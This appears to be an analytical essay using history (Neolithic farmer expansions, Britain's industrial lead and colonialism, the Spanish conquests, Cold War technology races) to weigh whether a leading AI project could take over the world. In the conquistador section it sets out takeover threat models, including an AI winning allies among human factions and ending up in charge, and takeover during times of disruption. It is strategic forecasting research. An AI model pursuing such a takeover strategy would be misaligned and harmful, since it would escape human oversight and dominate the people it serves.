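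Farmers replaced 70–100% of local ancestry in Europe between 6500 and 4000 BCE, according to *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026). *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* reports that a typical Neolithic European had about 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry, and the forager share rose over time as farming communities absorbed neighbouring foragers. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024) finds lower forager shares, rarely above 10%, but 27–43% among early farmers in Portugal. In Britain, incoming farmers seem to have replaced the foragers completely.

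Farmers in Europe did considerably better than Hanson supposed. This weakens his claim that early entrants gained less with each transition, because the drop in gains from the first humans to the first farmers looks smaller. But geneticists have taken the most samples in Europe, and treating it as typical would be a mistake.

### Where foragers kept their place

*Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a "great divide" running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. Farmers largely replaced foragers west of it, but to the east, local foragers remained until about 5,000 years ago with no noticeable farmer ancestry, and cultivation and herding arrived several thousand years later than in the west. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* finds that the same population lived around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine for more than 4,000 years. Some foragers also persisted close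 to farmers. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports people with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BCE.

People in the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany kept about 50% forager ancestry for some 3,000 years longer than most of Europe. Olalde and colleagues found only forager lineages on the men's Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, but mostly farmer lineages in DNA inherited from mothers. This is likely because forager communities took in women from farming villages, who probably brought knowledge of farming with them. The land also protected these communities. It was rich in fish and game and poorly suited to the farmers' full set of crops and animals, so they could keep foraging and add just a few of each.

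Elsewhere, followers copied farming on a larger scale. In north-western Africa, migrants from Iberia introduced farming about 7,400 years ago and local groups soon adopted it, according to *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant*. Further east along the coast, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) found that forager ancestry largely persisted, in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*.

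The clearest case comes from Gansu in north-western China. *Western Crops Reached Gansu Without Western People* (Anthropology.net, 2026) reports that wheat, barley, cattle and sheep arrived from the west around 4,000 years ago, but that 149 ancient genomes contain no trace of the people who had domesticated them. Northern China had already been growing millet for more than 2,000 years. That may be why nobody displaced the people of Gansu, since a population that already farms can add a new crop without first losing its land to a denser neighbour. If so, a follower is most exposed before it adopts the new way of growing at all, and being second or third to adopt a particular technique matters much less.

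### How farmers displaced foragers

Farming supports more people on the same land than foraging. LaPolice and colleagues started one of their models with foragers at one-twentieth of the farmers' density. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues used the genomes of 67 people to estimate that the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers' (*Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, 2025). Effective population is roughly the number of breeding people needed to account for the genetic diversity. Settled life was also associated with more births. At 3% growth a year, a farming population with land to spare would double in about 23 years and grow about twentyfold in a century.

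Archaeologists associate early farming with poorer nutrition and more infectious disease. A farming population could still grow and displace neighbouring foragers, even if the average farmer lived worse than the average forager. Farmers' diseases may also have killed foragers, but the simulations reproduce the replacement without that effect.

The farmers' greater numbers alone can account for much of the change in ancestry. If farmers in a valley came to outnumber its foragers five to one, and the two groups then merged peacefully, the forager share of the merged population would be one-sixth, or 17%, close to the 20% in a typical Neolithic genome. A replacement of 80% is therefore poor evidence of conquest. Tsoupas and colleagues inferred only limited competition between the groups. Farmers and foragers lived alongside each other for many generations, and mixing increased locally over time.

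There was also violence. Massacre sites, mass graves and abandoned settlements date from a crisis in the first farming culture to spread across central Europe. But nothing in the record points to a common plan or command behind the expansion. The farming front moved about 30 km in a generation, so a family could clear a field in the next valley without intending, or even knowing, that its descendants would occupy a continent.

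### The Bantu expansion

The same mechanism worked on a similar scale in Africa. Between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago, people speaking Bantu languages began to spread from the border region of Cameroon and Nigeria. About 350 million people now speak more than 500 of these languages across nine million square kilometres. *Genetic variation reveals large-scale population expansion and migration* (Li, Schlebusch and Jakobsson, 2014) confirmed that the spread was largely a movement of people and not of language alone. The migrants carried a farming tradition well suited to the climate south of the equator, according to *On the edge of Bantu expansions*.

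*The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,763 people, most of them Bantu speakers from 147 populations. Genetic diversity fell steadily with distance from western Africa, as expected if small groups repeatedly left existing settlements to found new ones, each taking only part of the parent group's diversity. The migrants also had children with the people they met, so southern Bantu speakers have some ancestry from southern African foragers and herders, and western Bantu speakers have some from rainforest hunter-gatherers.

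A chain of this kind spreads a population very effectively, but the people at the start have no control over those at the far end. Bantu speakers reached southern Africa 1,200 to 2,000 years ago, according to *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone*. By then, thousands of years had passed since the first migrants set out.

Herding had reached southern Africa earlier, mainly through imitation. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* traces its spread southward from a site in Namibia dated to 280 BC. Since livestock came to the region largely through imitation but the farming population came largely through migration, there is probably no fixed rule for predicting which to expect.

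### States came thousands of years later

Early farmers would have needed something like a state to rule others over a wide area, and they did not have one. *Transition to agriculture and first state presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2021) estimates when farming and states first appeared in the territories of 159 present-day countries. It dates farming from when a substantial population lived mainly on crops and livestock, well after the first domesticated plants. Where a state arose with no earlier state nearby to imitate, it came on average 3,406 years after farming. Social classes often emerged after farming but before the state. The earliest state appeared in what is now Iraq around 3500–3400 BCE.

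An earlier start in farming brought an earlier state, but much of the lead disappeared. Outside the few places where states arose independently, taking up farming 1,000 years earlier predicts a state only 317 to 430 years earlier. In 72 of the 159 territories, outsiders imposed the first state by annexation or colonisation, and the people who had farmed there first came under foreign rule.

### The farmers are replaced

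Around 5,000 years ago, herders from the grasslands north of the Black Sea began to spread across Europe. Their ancestry reached most of the continent within about 1,000 years, faster than farming had. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* reports that by about 2600 BC, the newcomers and their descendants in central Europe drew most of their ancestry from those grasslands.

Migrants from the lower Rhine and Meuse, whom archaeologists call Bell Beaker users after their pottery, largely replaced Britain's earlier farmers. Olalde and colleagues estimate that in the Early Bronze Age about 92% of British ancestry came from these migrants and at most 8% from the earlier farmers. In Denmark, the farming population lasted only about 1,000 years before newcomers with steppe ancestry replaced it, according to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*. In Iberia, by contrast,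 local farmers contributed more than half of the later ancestry.

The broad farmer lineage that began in Anatolia survived even in Britain, because the migrants carried some farmer ancestry from the continent. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* puts this ancestry at about 20% among newcomers in the south-west, some of whom buried their dead in the old farmers' tombs. But the farming communities that had taken Britain from its foragers did not keep the island.

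The steppe herders were themselves latecomers to herding. About 65% of their ancestry came from people related to hunter-gatherers of the middle Don, and 35% from people related to hunter-gatherers of the Caucasus. While farmers were filling western Europe, the Don foragers lived on the far side of the great divide. Their descendants, who kept kinds of livestock first domesticated in the Middle East, later replaced much of the population that had brought farming to Europe. The cause of the migration is still unknown, so it cannot be attributed to better technology. But the replacement does show that a lead of several thousand years was not enough for Europe's farmers to keep their land.

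The evidence on wealth is more mixed. Borcan and colleagues cite research linking an earlier start in farming to higher incomes in 1500 CE across countries worldwide. But Olsson and Paik found that, within the area that received farming from the Near East, the regions that farmed earliest are now poorer than those that started later.

### The timescale in doublings

Hanson's 900-year doubling time for farming allows a rough comparison with faster transitions.

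| Process | Years | Farming-era doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the first domesticated cereals to Mexican maize | 2,000–3,000 | 2.2–3.3 |
| Farming crosses Europe | over 3,000 | over 3.3 |
| Bantu speakers reach southern Africa | 2,000–4,800 | 2.2–5.3 |
| Farming to a state with no earlier model nearby | 3,406 | 3.8 |
| Steppe ancestry reaches most of Europe | about 1,000 | 1.1 |

If the economy doubled every month in the next growth mode and everything else sped up in proportion, farming's spread across Europe would correspond to a little over three months. The proportional speed-up is doubtful, since farming spread at the speed at which people walked, married and raised children.

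The doubling time of the whole economy can also greatly understate how fast a leader with plenty of room could outgrow its rivals. Farmers at the frontier could double their numbers in 23 years, about forty times as fast as the farming world as a whole. Land limited their growth. Once a valley was full, growth had to come from the next one, so the total population rose slowly even though numbers at the frontier were always growing quickly.

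In Europe, followers fared worse than Hanson's account implied. A population that was late to farm could lose most of its share of the next thousand years' descendants, even though it could see its neighbours farming. The European record is weaker evidence about control. No band of early farmers ruled the others, but none had an army, a treasury or a way of sending orders across a continent, and nearly four doublings passed before the first states appeared. The record therefore doesn't show whether a group that already had a chain of command could have used the same advantage to rule the others.

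## What the first industrial powers gained

Unlike the early farmers, Britain in 1770 had a parliament, a tax system and the world's strongest navy, so the industrial revolution is a better test of whether a lead brings control. The result depends on who counts as the first mover. Inventors and their firms got rich at most. Britain gained a larger share of world output for about a century, and the largest empire in history. Western Europe and its "offshoots" (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) came to control most of the world's land, though they never had a common government.

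### Inventors and their firms

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. A court cancelled his main patents in 1785, after which anyone could build his machines. When he died in 1792, he was worth about half a million pounds, roughly a quarter of one per cent of Britain's annual income. Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, did much worse. He never patented it, and Parliament gave him £5,000 in 1812, when more than four million mule spindles were running in other people's mills.

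James Watt kept his lead for longer. He patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. His firm usually charged customers a third of the money they saved on coal. But he and his partner Matthew Boulton had to sue engine builders who copied the design. Watt relied on the state's courts to protect his income, so he was in no position to take over the state.

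### Britain's share of world output

The best-known long-run estimates of national output are in Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). They adjust for price differences between countries, and the figures before 1820 rely more on conjecture than the later ones.

| Share of world output (%) | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (United Kingdom) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
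| Western Europe, including Britain | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| India | 24.4 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output in each of these benchmark years. The American economy was 98% as large as Britain's in 1870 and 2.3 times as large by 1913, when Germany's economy was also larger than Britain's.

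China's share of world output fell by almost three-quarters between 1820 and 1913. Its own output rose by about 6%, but world output almost quadrupled. Transport Geography's *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* explains why China and India had started with such high shares. Irrigated rice fed very large populations, and a country's output depended mainly on how many people it could feed until mechanisation weakened that link.

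Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses Britain's rise as a guide to what a leader in AI might gain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution". A footnote in the LessWrong version says the share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900.

The eightfold figure is arithmetically correct, but it counts from 1500, more than 250 years before Arkwright's mill. On Maddison's unrounded figures, Britain's share rose 7.9-fold from 1500 to 1870, but 3.1-fold from 1700 and only 1.7-fold from 1820. The industrial revolution began between those last two dates, so a fair figure for it is between 1.7 and 3.1. Much of the rest of the eightfold rise came from two centuries of farming, trade and shipping.

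Britain's share of world manufacturing grew much more than its share of the world economy. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, 23% in 1880 and 14% in 1913. So a first mover can dominate the new sector while its share of the whole economy rises far less.

Growth was also slow by later standards. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per head grew 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, a pace at which income takes about 145 years to double. In his account, Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank rarely and only mildly.

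### How quickly others followed

Followers copied individual techniques within a few decades, but took much longer to match British incomes. The income figures below come from Maddison's estimates.

| Country | Early powered cotton mill | First steam railway | Income per head, 1870 (Britain = 100) | 1913 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1771 | 1825 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Germany | 1784 | 1835 | 58 | 74 | 100 |
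| United States | 1790 | 1830 | 77 | 108 | 139 |
| Belgium | about 1801 | 1835 | 84 | 86 | 101 |
| Japan | 1867 | 1872 | 23 | 28 | 95 |

The delays shortened over time. Belgium was about 30 years behind Britain with cotton mills but ten years behind with railways, and Japan's delay fell from 96 years to 47. Followers could also buy the new technology. Germany's first railway had a locomotive from Robert Stephenson's works in Newcastle and an English driver.

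The United States caught up with British income per head by 1913. Belgium and Germany, set back by two world wars, caught up only by 1973, and Japan followed between 1973 and 2001. The date for the United States is disputed. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* points out that Maddison's method, which works backwards from modern figures, conflicts with estimates made directly from the prices and incomes of the time.

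Britain lost its lead in industry much sooner than its lead in overall wealth. Maddison reports Broadberry's finding that American manufacturing was more productive than British manufacturing by the mid-nineteenth century. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, an American industrial worker produced 50% more than a British one in 1870 and twice as much by the eve of the First World War. Britain stayed richer overall for a while because a smaller share of its people worked on farms. According to Broadberry, America and Germany later overtook Britain mostly because workers left agriculture and services improved.

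Maddison's figures also give a rough measure of Britain's lead in years. Germany had passed Britain's 1820 income per head by 1870, so it was less than 50 years behind. Japan passed that level between 1913 and 1950, so it was 93 to 130 years behind. Britain's economy was doubling about every 34 years between 1820 and 1870. At that rate, Britain led Germany by less than one and a half doublings and Japan by about three or four.

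### The bans on skilled workers and machines

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its technology. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers in wool, metals and several other trades to work abroad. A worker who did not return within six months of an official warning could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. Later acts raised the penalties and, from 1750 into the 1780s, banned the export of tools and machines, first for making textiles and then for working iron.

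People evaded these laws by emigrating with their skills or smuggling out machinery. Samuel Slater, who had been apprenticed to Jedediah Strutt, one of Arkwright's partners, sailed for the United States in 1789 without telling anyone his plans. He rebuilt Arkwright's machinery from memory in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, where it was spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Lieven Bauwens, a merchant from Ghent, smuggled out spinning mules in pieces and hired British workers to run them. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, settled in Verviers in 1799 and built wool-spinning machines there. His son John then opened a works near Liège that sold machinery across Europe. By 1825, perhaps 2,000 skilled British workers were living on the Continent.

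Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824. It let the government license machinery exports from 1825 and dropped the export ban altogether in 1843. By then, British machine makers were complaining that the ban merely sent foreign customers to their competitors.

The bans may have slowed some followers, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the wars with France, which disrupted contact between Britain and the Continent for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. Many followers also lacked cheap coal, experienced mechanics or enough customers. The policy remained weak because thousands of workers knew the techniques, and any of them could earn more by leaving. A state could more easily guard a technique that only a few people understood, or one that needed equipment nobody could carry away or rebuild.

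### Britain and its neighbours

Maddison's figures partly support Hanson's claim in *Outside View of Singularity* that the winner was Western Europe, not Britain alone. Britain produced 13% of Western Europe's output in 1700, 23% in 1820, 27% in 1870 and 25% in 1913. It hardly gained on its neighbours after 1820, as Hanson claimed. But its share of the region's output nearly doubled between 1700 and 1913, while the region's share of world output rose by only half.

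Hanson's claim holds better if the group includes the offshoots. Britain's share of the combined output of Western Europe and the offshoots rose from 13% in 1700 to 21% in both 1820 and 1870, then fell to 15% in 1913. Over the same period, the group's share of world output rose from 22% to 54%.

Hanson's explanation is that Britain could not have industrialised alone. In *Britain Was Too Small* he quotes an economic model from the *American Economic Review* that estimates how Britain would have fared without some of its trading partners. In the model, the industrial revolution would have looked much the same without the Americas, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar and timber elsewhere. But if a victorious France had cut Britain off from Europe, Africa and Asia, British income per head would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%.

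This result suggests that a small first mover would struggle to dominate, since it would depend even more on others. It also shows that Hanson's peaceful-sounding account is incomplete, because the economists he quotes attributed the scale of the revolution to technology combined with the military power that gave Britain easy access to foreign markets. Britain could therefore sometimes get what it needed from other countries without their consent.

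### How industry became power over others

Steam first changed warfare on rivers. In the First Opium War (1839–42), British steamers such as the *Nemesis* went up shallow Chinese rivers against wind and current, towing sailing warships. China had to open more ports and hand over Hong Kong.

In tropical Africa, disease had stopped Europeans more effectively than armies had. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost more than a quarter of its Europeans, mostly to fever. On the same river in 1854, the crew of the steamer *Pleiad* took quinine every day, and all the Europeans came back alive.

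Guns improved over the next few decades. A soldier with a musket could fire two or three shots a minute and had to stand up to reload. With the breech-loading rifles that armies adopted from the 1860s, he could lie down and fire several times faster. The Maxim machine gun of 1884 fired about 600 rounds a minute.

Britain combined these advantages at Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898. Herbert Kitchener's engineers had built a railway across the Nubian Desert to supply his army, and gunboats had brought artillery up the Nile. His 26,000 men, most of them Egyptian and Sudanese, faced about 50,000 supporters of the Mahdist state. Around 11,000 Mahdists and 48 of Kitchener's men died that day.

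By the usual estimate, Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and 84% in 1914. These figures include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States, so they describe the reach of a group of peoples, not any single empire. Europeans held roughly a tenth of Africa in the 1870s, but by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent.

Britain was also far more powerful than its share of world output would suggest. In 1913 it had 2.5% of the world's people and produced 8.2% of the world's goods and services. But the British government ruled 19.5% of the world's people, counting only Britain and India.

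### What came before industry

Industry cannot explain the 35% of the world that Europeans already controlled in 1800. Spain and Portugal had conquered their American empires long before the steam engine, and Russian expeditions had crossed Siberia to the Pacific by 1639.

Britain's hold on India also began too early to be a result of the Industrial Revolution. The East India Company, a private trading firm with its own army, won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 with muskets, cannon and a deal with one of the enemy's commanders. It gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, four years before Watt's steam engine patent, and by 1818 it dominated most of the subcontinent. This is a precedent for a company ruling a country, but Parliament supervised the company more closely from the 1770s, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

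The income gap had also opened early, and industry widened it. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* estimates that Western Europe, North America, Australasia and Japan together had twice the average income of the rest of the world by 1820, and seven times as much by 1998.

Even after 1800, machine guns account for less of Europe's expansion than their fame suggests. The share of the world's land that Europeans controlled rose by 49 percentage points between 1800 and 1914, and 32 of those points came by 1878, six years before Maxim built his gun. Much of that land was in North America, Australia and Central Asia, where settlers and soldiers spread over thinly populated country. Industry provided railways, steamships and better rifles, which sped up an expansion that was already three centuries old.

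### A ruling bloc with no ruler

Hanson asks whether the country that started the new growth mode overtook the other countries close to it, and after 1820 Britain mostly did not. Writers who focus on colonialism look at what happened to people further away. Within about a century of the first steam railways, a group of industrial countries and their former colonies controlled most of the planet. Britain, for example, defeated a Sudanese army at Omdurman even though it had failed to outgrow Germany.

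The colonial empires of the first industrial powers are a serious objection to the reassuring argument that no group took over the world after the industrial revolution, so none is likely to after an intelligence explosion. But these powers did not act under a single authority. They sometimes agreed on how to divide other people's land, as at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, and in 1914 they went to war with each other. Most of their colonies became independent in the three decades after 1945.

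Competition among the leading powers did little to protect the rest of the world. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, Davidson considered whether competing AI companies would have to leave most of the gains from trade to the firms that supply factories and materials. A commenter answered that in 1500 most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe, and many European companies and nations competed for them. The suppliers still did not capture most of the gains, in large part because Europeans could use force. Davidson granted in the same discussion that military pressure can affect how the gains from trade are divided, "like with colonialism".

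Some other countries stayed independent by buying weapons and machines from the industrial powers. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II spent years importing modern rifles, many of them from Europe, and his army routed an Italian invasion force at Adwa in 1896. Japan bought spinning machines, railways and warships, and hired foreign engineers to train its own.

India's experience suggests that early political control can slow the copying of new techniques. Investors in Bombay opened a steam-powered cotton mill in the 1850s, about a decade before Japan had one. But Japan's government could direct its own taxes, schools and contracts towards industry, whereas Britain governed India and kept the Indian market open to British cloth. By 1913 Japanese income per head was about twice India's, up from 1.3 times in 1820. Self-government was not the only difference between the two countries, but it would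 help explain why Japan moved ahead despite starting later. A first mover that gains political control early may not need to keep its techniques secret, because it can decide how far others use them.

### Carvalho's comparison with colonialism

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks colonialism may be a better guide to AI than earlier waves of automation. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which AI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and destroys people's ability to look after themselves. He calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule the closest precedent. He is comparing what happened inside those societies, and does not predict that one country will conquer the rest.

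The first mover in his scenario is an "AI complex", in which leading AI companies merge with their own state's security services and military. It could pressure other countries by cutting off their access to AI, much as a union can pressure an employer by withdrawing labour. But the leading country's own citizens are among those most at risk.

His political argument starts by explaining why industrialisation did not end in disaster for workers. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared unrest and needed people to run the factories. Voting rights and the welfare state followed. If AI and robots do the work and also police the population, elites will have much less reason to keep those concessions in place.

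Carvalho then describes how people's skills might collapse. Suppose an AI system improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them. Fewer students will learn programming, so the next generation is weaker and the same system beats 95% of it. Firms automate more of the work, and young people have fewer skilled adults to learn from. He sees a similar loop in colonised societies, where governments took land and children and suppressed religious and economic customs. Many communities could then neither keep up their old way of life nor join the new economy.

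An obvious weakness of the comparison is that colonial governments did this damage by force, while students who give up programming because a machine is better at it still have their families, land and language. Carvalho's milder example, the samurai, avoids that problem. Japan's best swordsmen lost their position to conscripted peasants with rifles, in a country that no foreign power had conquered and that was industrialising successfully.

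Carvalho accepts that economic power would be less concentrated if advanced AI is cheap to build, which he thought became more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But he does not think cheap AI would restore workers' bargaining power or stop skills from decaying. Competition among many AI developers could therefore prevent any one of them from dominating and still leave most people with far less power than they have now.

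## Conquests and technology races won with a lead

Averages over a whole era can obscure conquests by small groups. In Mexico and Peru, a few hundred Spaniards began conquests that brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. These expeditions were closer in size to an AI project than Britain was, so they are better evidence of what a small first mover can do. In the later races for nuclear weapons and rockets, the first mover was a state, and its lead over the nearest rival can be measured in months.

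### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He was answering people who think a project must become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

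| Commander | European force | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon in 1519 | Aztec Empire, several million people | The capital, Tenochtitlán, fell in August 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men in 1532 | Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec | Emperor captured in 1532; Spanish control complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men, with warships | Ports and fleets around the Indian Ocean | Took Goa (1510), Malacca (1511) and Hormuz (1515); failed at Aden (1513) |

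Cortés entered Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people, as a guest in November 1519. He took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. The governor of Cuba, who had not authorised a conquest, sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city's people then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out on the night of 30 June 1520 with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies.

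Pizarro met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. According to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor, seized him and massacred his guards. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and ruled through other Inca nobles.

Albuquerque wanted strategic ports rather than whole empires, because Portugal planned to control Indian Ocean trade by holding enough of them. Kokotajlo describes the plan as complete by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year, so the Red Sea route stayed open to Portugal's rivals.

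Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these results. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the invaders' experience also mattered. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once.

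### Allies who expected something else

Cortés's allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press), the historian Matthew Restall puts Spaniards at less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Late in June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were losing ground, and the city fell on 13 August.

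Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) describes how the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a refuge after the Aztecs drove him from their capital.

One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group objected to using the Spanish conquests as a precedent, because the Spanish had far more than a few hundred men once local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would recruit people too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI, and the AI might turn out to be in charge at the end.

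This reply partly answers Christiano's calculation that a billion-dollar project would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. Cortés never had to match the Aztec economy, because he could use soldiers whom others had fed and trained. But the conquest also required his allies to misjudge what they were helping to build. Aztec emperors usually took tribute from defeated cities and left their politics and religion alone, and the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect that Spain would eventually govern much more directly. Even so, Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century. When Tenochtitlán fell, according to Restall, Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region, and fighting in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years.

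The small groups that began these conquests did not keep control for long, and large states across the ocean ended up with the territory. Portugal's king replaced Albuquerque in 1515, Spain sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, and rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541.

### Disease and civil war

In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, were the main cause of the American conquests. If he is right, the conquests show the danger of pandemics and are much weaker evidence about what small technical leads can do.

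*Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) dates the arrival of smallpox on the Mexican coast to April or May 1520, with the force sent to arrest Cortés. It reached Tenochtitlán in September or October and killed the emperor Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, eighty days into his reign. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to secure their loyalty, but his young successor had no time to do this, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. McCaa thinks smallpox killed a much larger share of the population than it did in Europe, though less than half.

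The epidemic also killed leaders on Cortés's side, including the Tlaxcalan who had persuaded his people to stay loyal after the defeat. Cortés told the Spanish king that the dead leaders' people had asked him to choose their successors. If that is true, the disease increased his power over his allies as well as weakening his enemies.

Kokotajlo pointed out that Cortés had got very far before smallpox hit the Aztecs, but Cortés had also lost the capital before the disease reached it. He retook the city only after the epidemic. Because he also gained many allies in between, the sequence doesn't prove that smallpox made the difference, but it makes it hard to treat the disease as incidental.

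The evidence from Peru is weaker. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports the first smallpox DNA from Inca lands, found in two of thirteen people buried at a site in northern Chile. Archaeology Magazine's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (2026) dates them to between 1492 and 1631, so the find cannot show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro. The emperor Huayna Capac died in 1527 of a disease that may have been smallpox, and his eldest son died soon afterwards.

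Two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war. Huascar held the capital, Cuzco, but the veteran army stayed loyal to Atahualpa, according to Osprey Publishing. Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* adds that Atahualpa's strongest armies were far from Cajamarca and that Pizarro, on his way there, had allied with groups that had grievances against Atahualpa.

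Kokotajlo answered Barnett that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been vastly stronger on paper than the invaders, and that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The caveat still seems right for Peru, where the invaders met an empire just out of a civil war. But it limits his conclusion less than Barnett supposed, because civil wars are common and the arrival of powerful AI could itself be a time of disruption.

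### How modest was the technical advantage?

Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, call the fighting in Mexico and Peru "a deeply unequal" contest because the defenders had no experience of steel weapons, handguns or effective cannon. Armies in Asia had firearms and steel swords. They write that Pizarro's 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India as they had brought down the Incas. Replying to similar points, Kokotajlo says that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times.

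Portugal's main advantages in the Indian Ocean were ships with heavy guns and forts that could withstand artillery. These were enough to take and hold ports, but not to conquer the large states inland. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful non-Western states. StrategyPage's review of his book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, says that Europeans in Africa and Asia mostly secured small coastal footholds.

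In these three cases, the wider the technical gap, the larger the conquest. The cases support the view that a small force with a large technical lead can take over a state, especially one in trouble. They are weaker evidence that a modest lead is enough.

### Races for bombs, satellites and rockets

Bostrom used twentieth-century technology races to estimate how large a lead to expect. According to KatjaGrace's summary, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of those following them. The table below shows gaps from races of the kind he used, measured from the leader's first successful test or flight to the runner-up's. The last row instead uses the dates when each side deployed the missiles.

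| Technology | Leader | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
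| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Bostrom expected the leading project to go through the takeoff alone if the takeoff is shorter than its lead. If the gaps between AI projects are similar to those in the table, a three-month takeoff would be shorter than all but one of the gaps, but a three-year takeoff would be shorter than only two.

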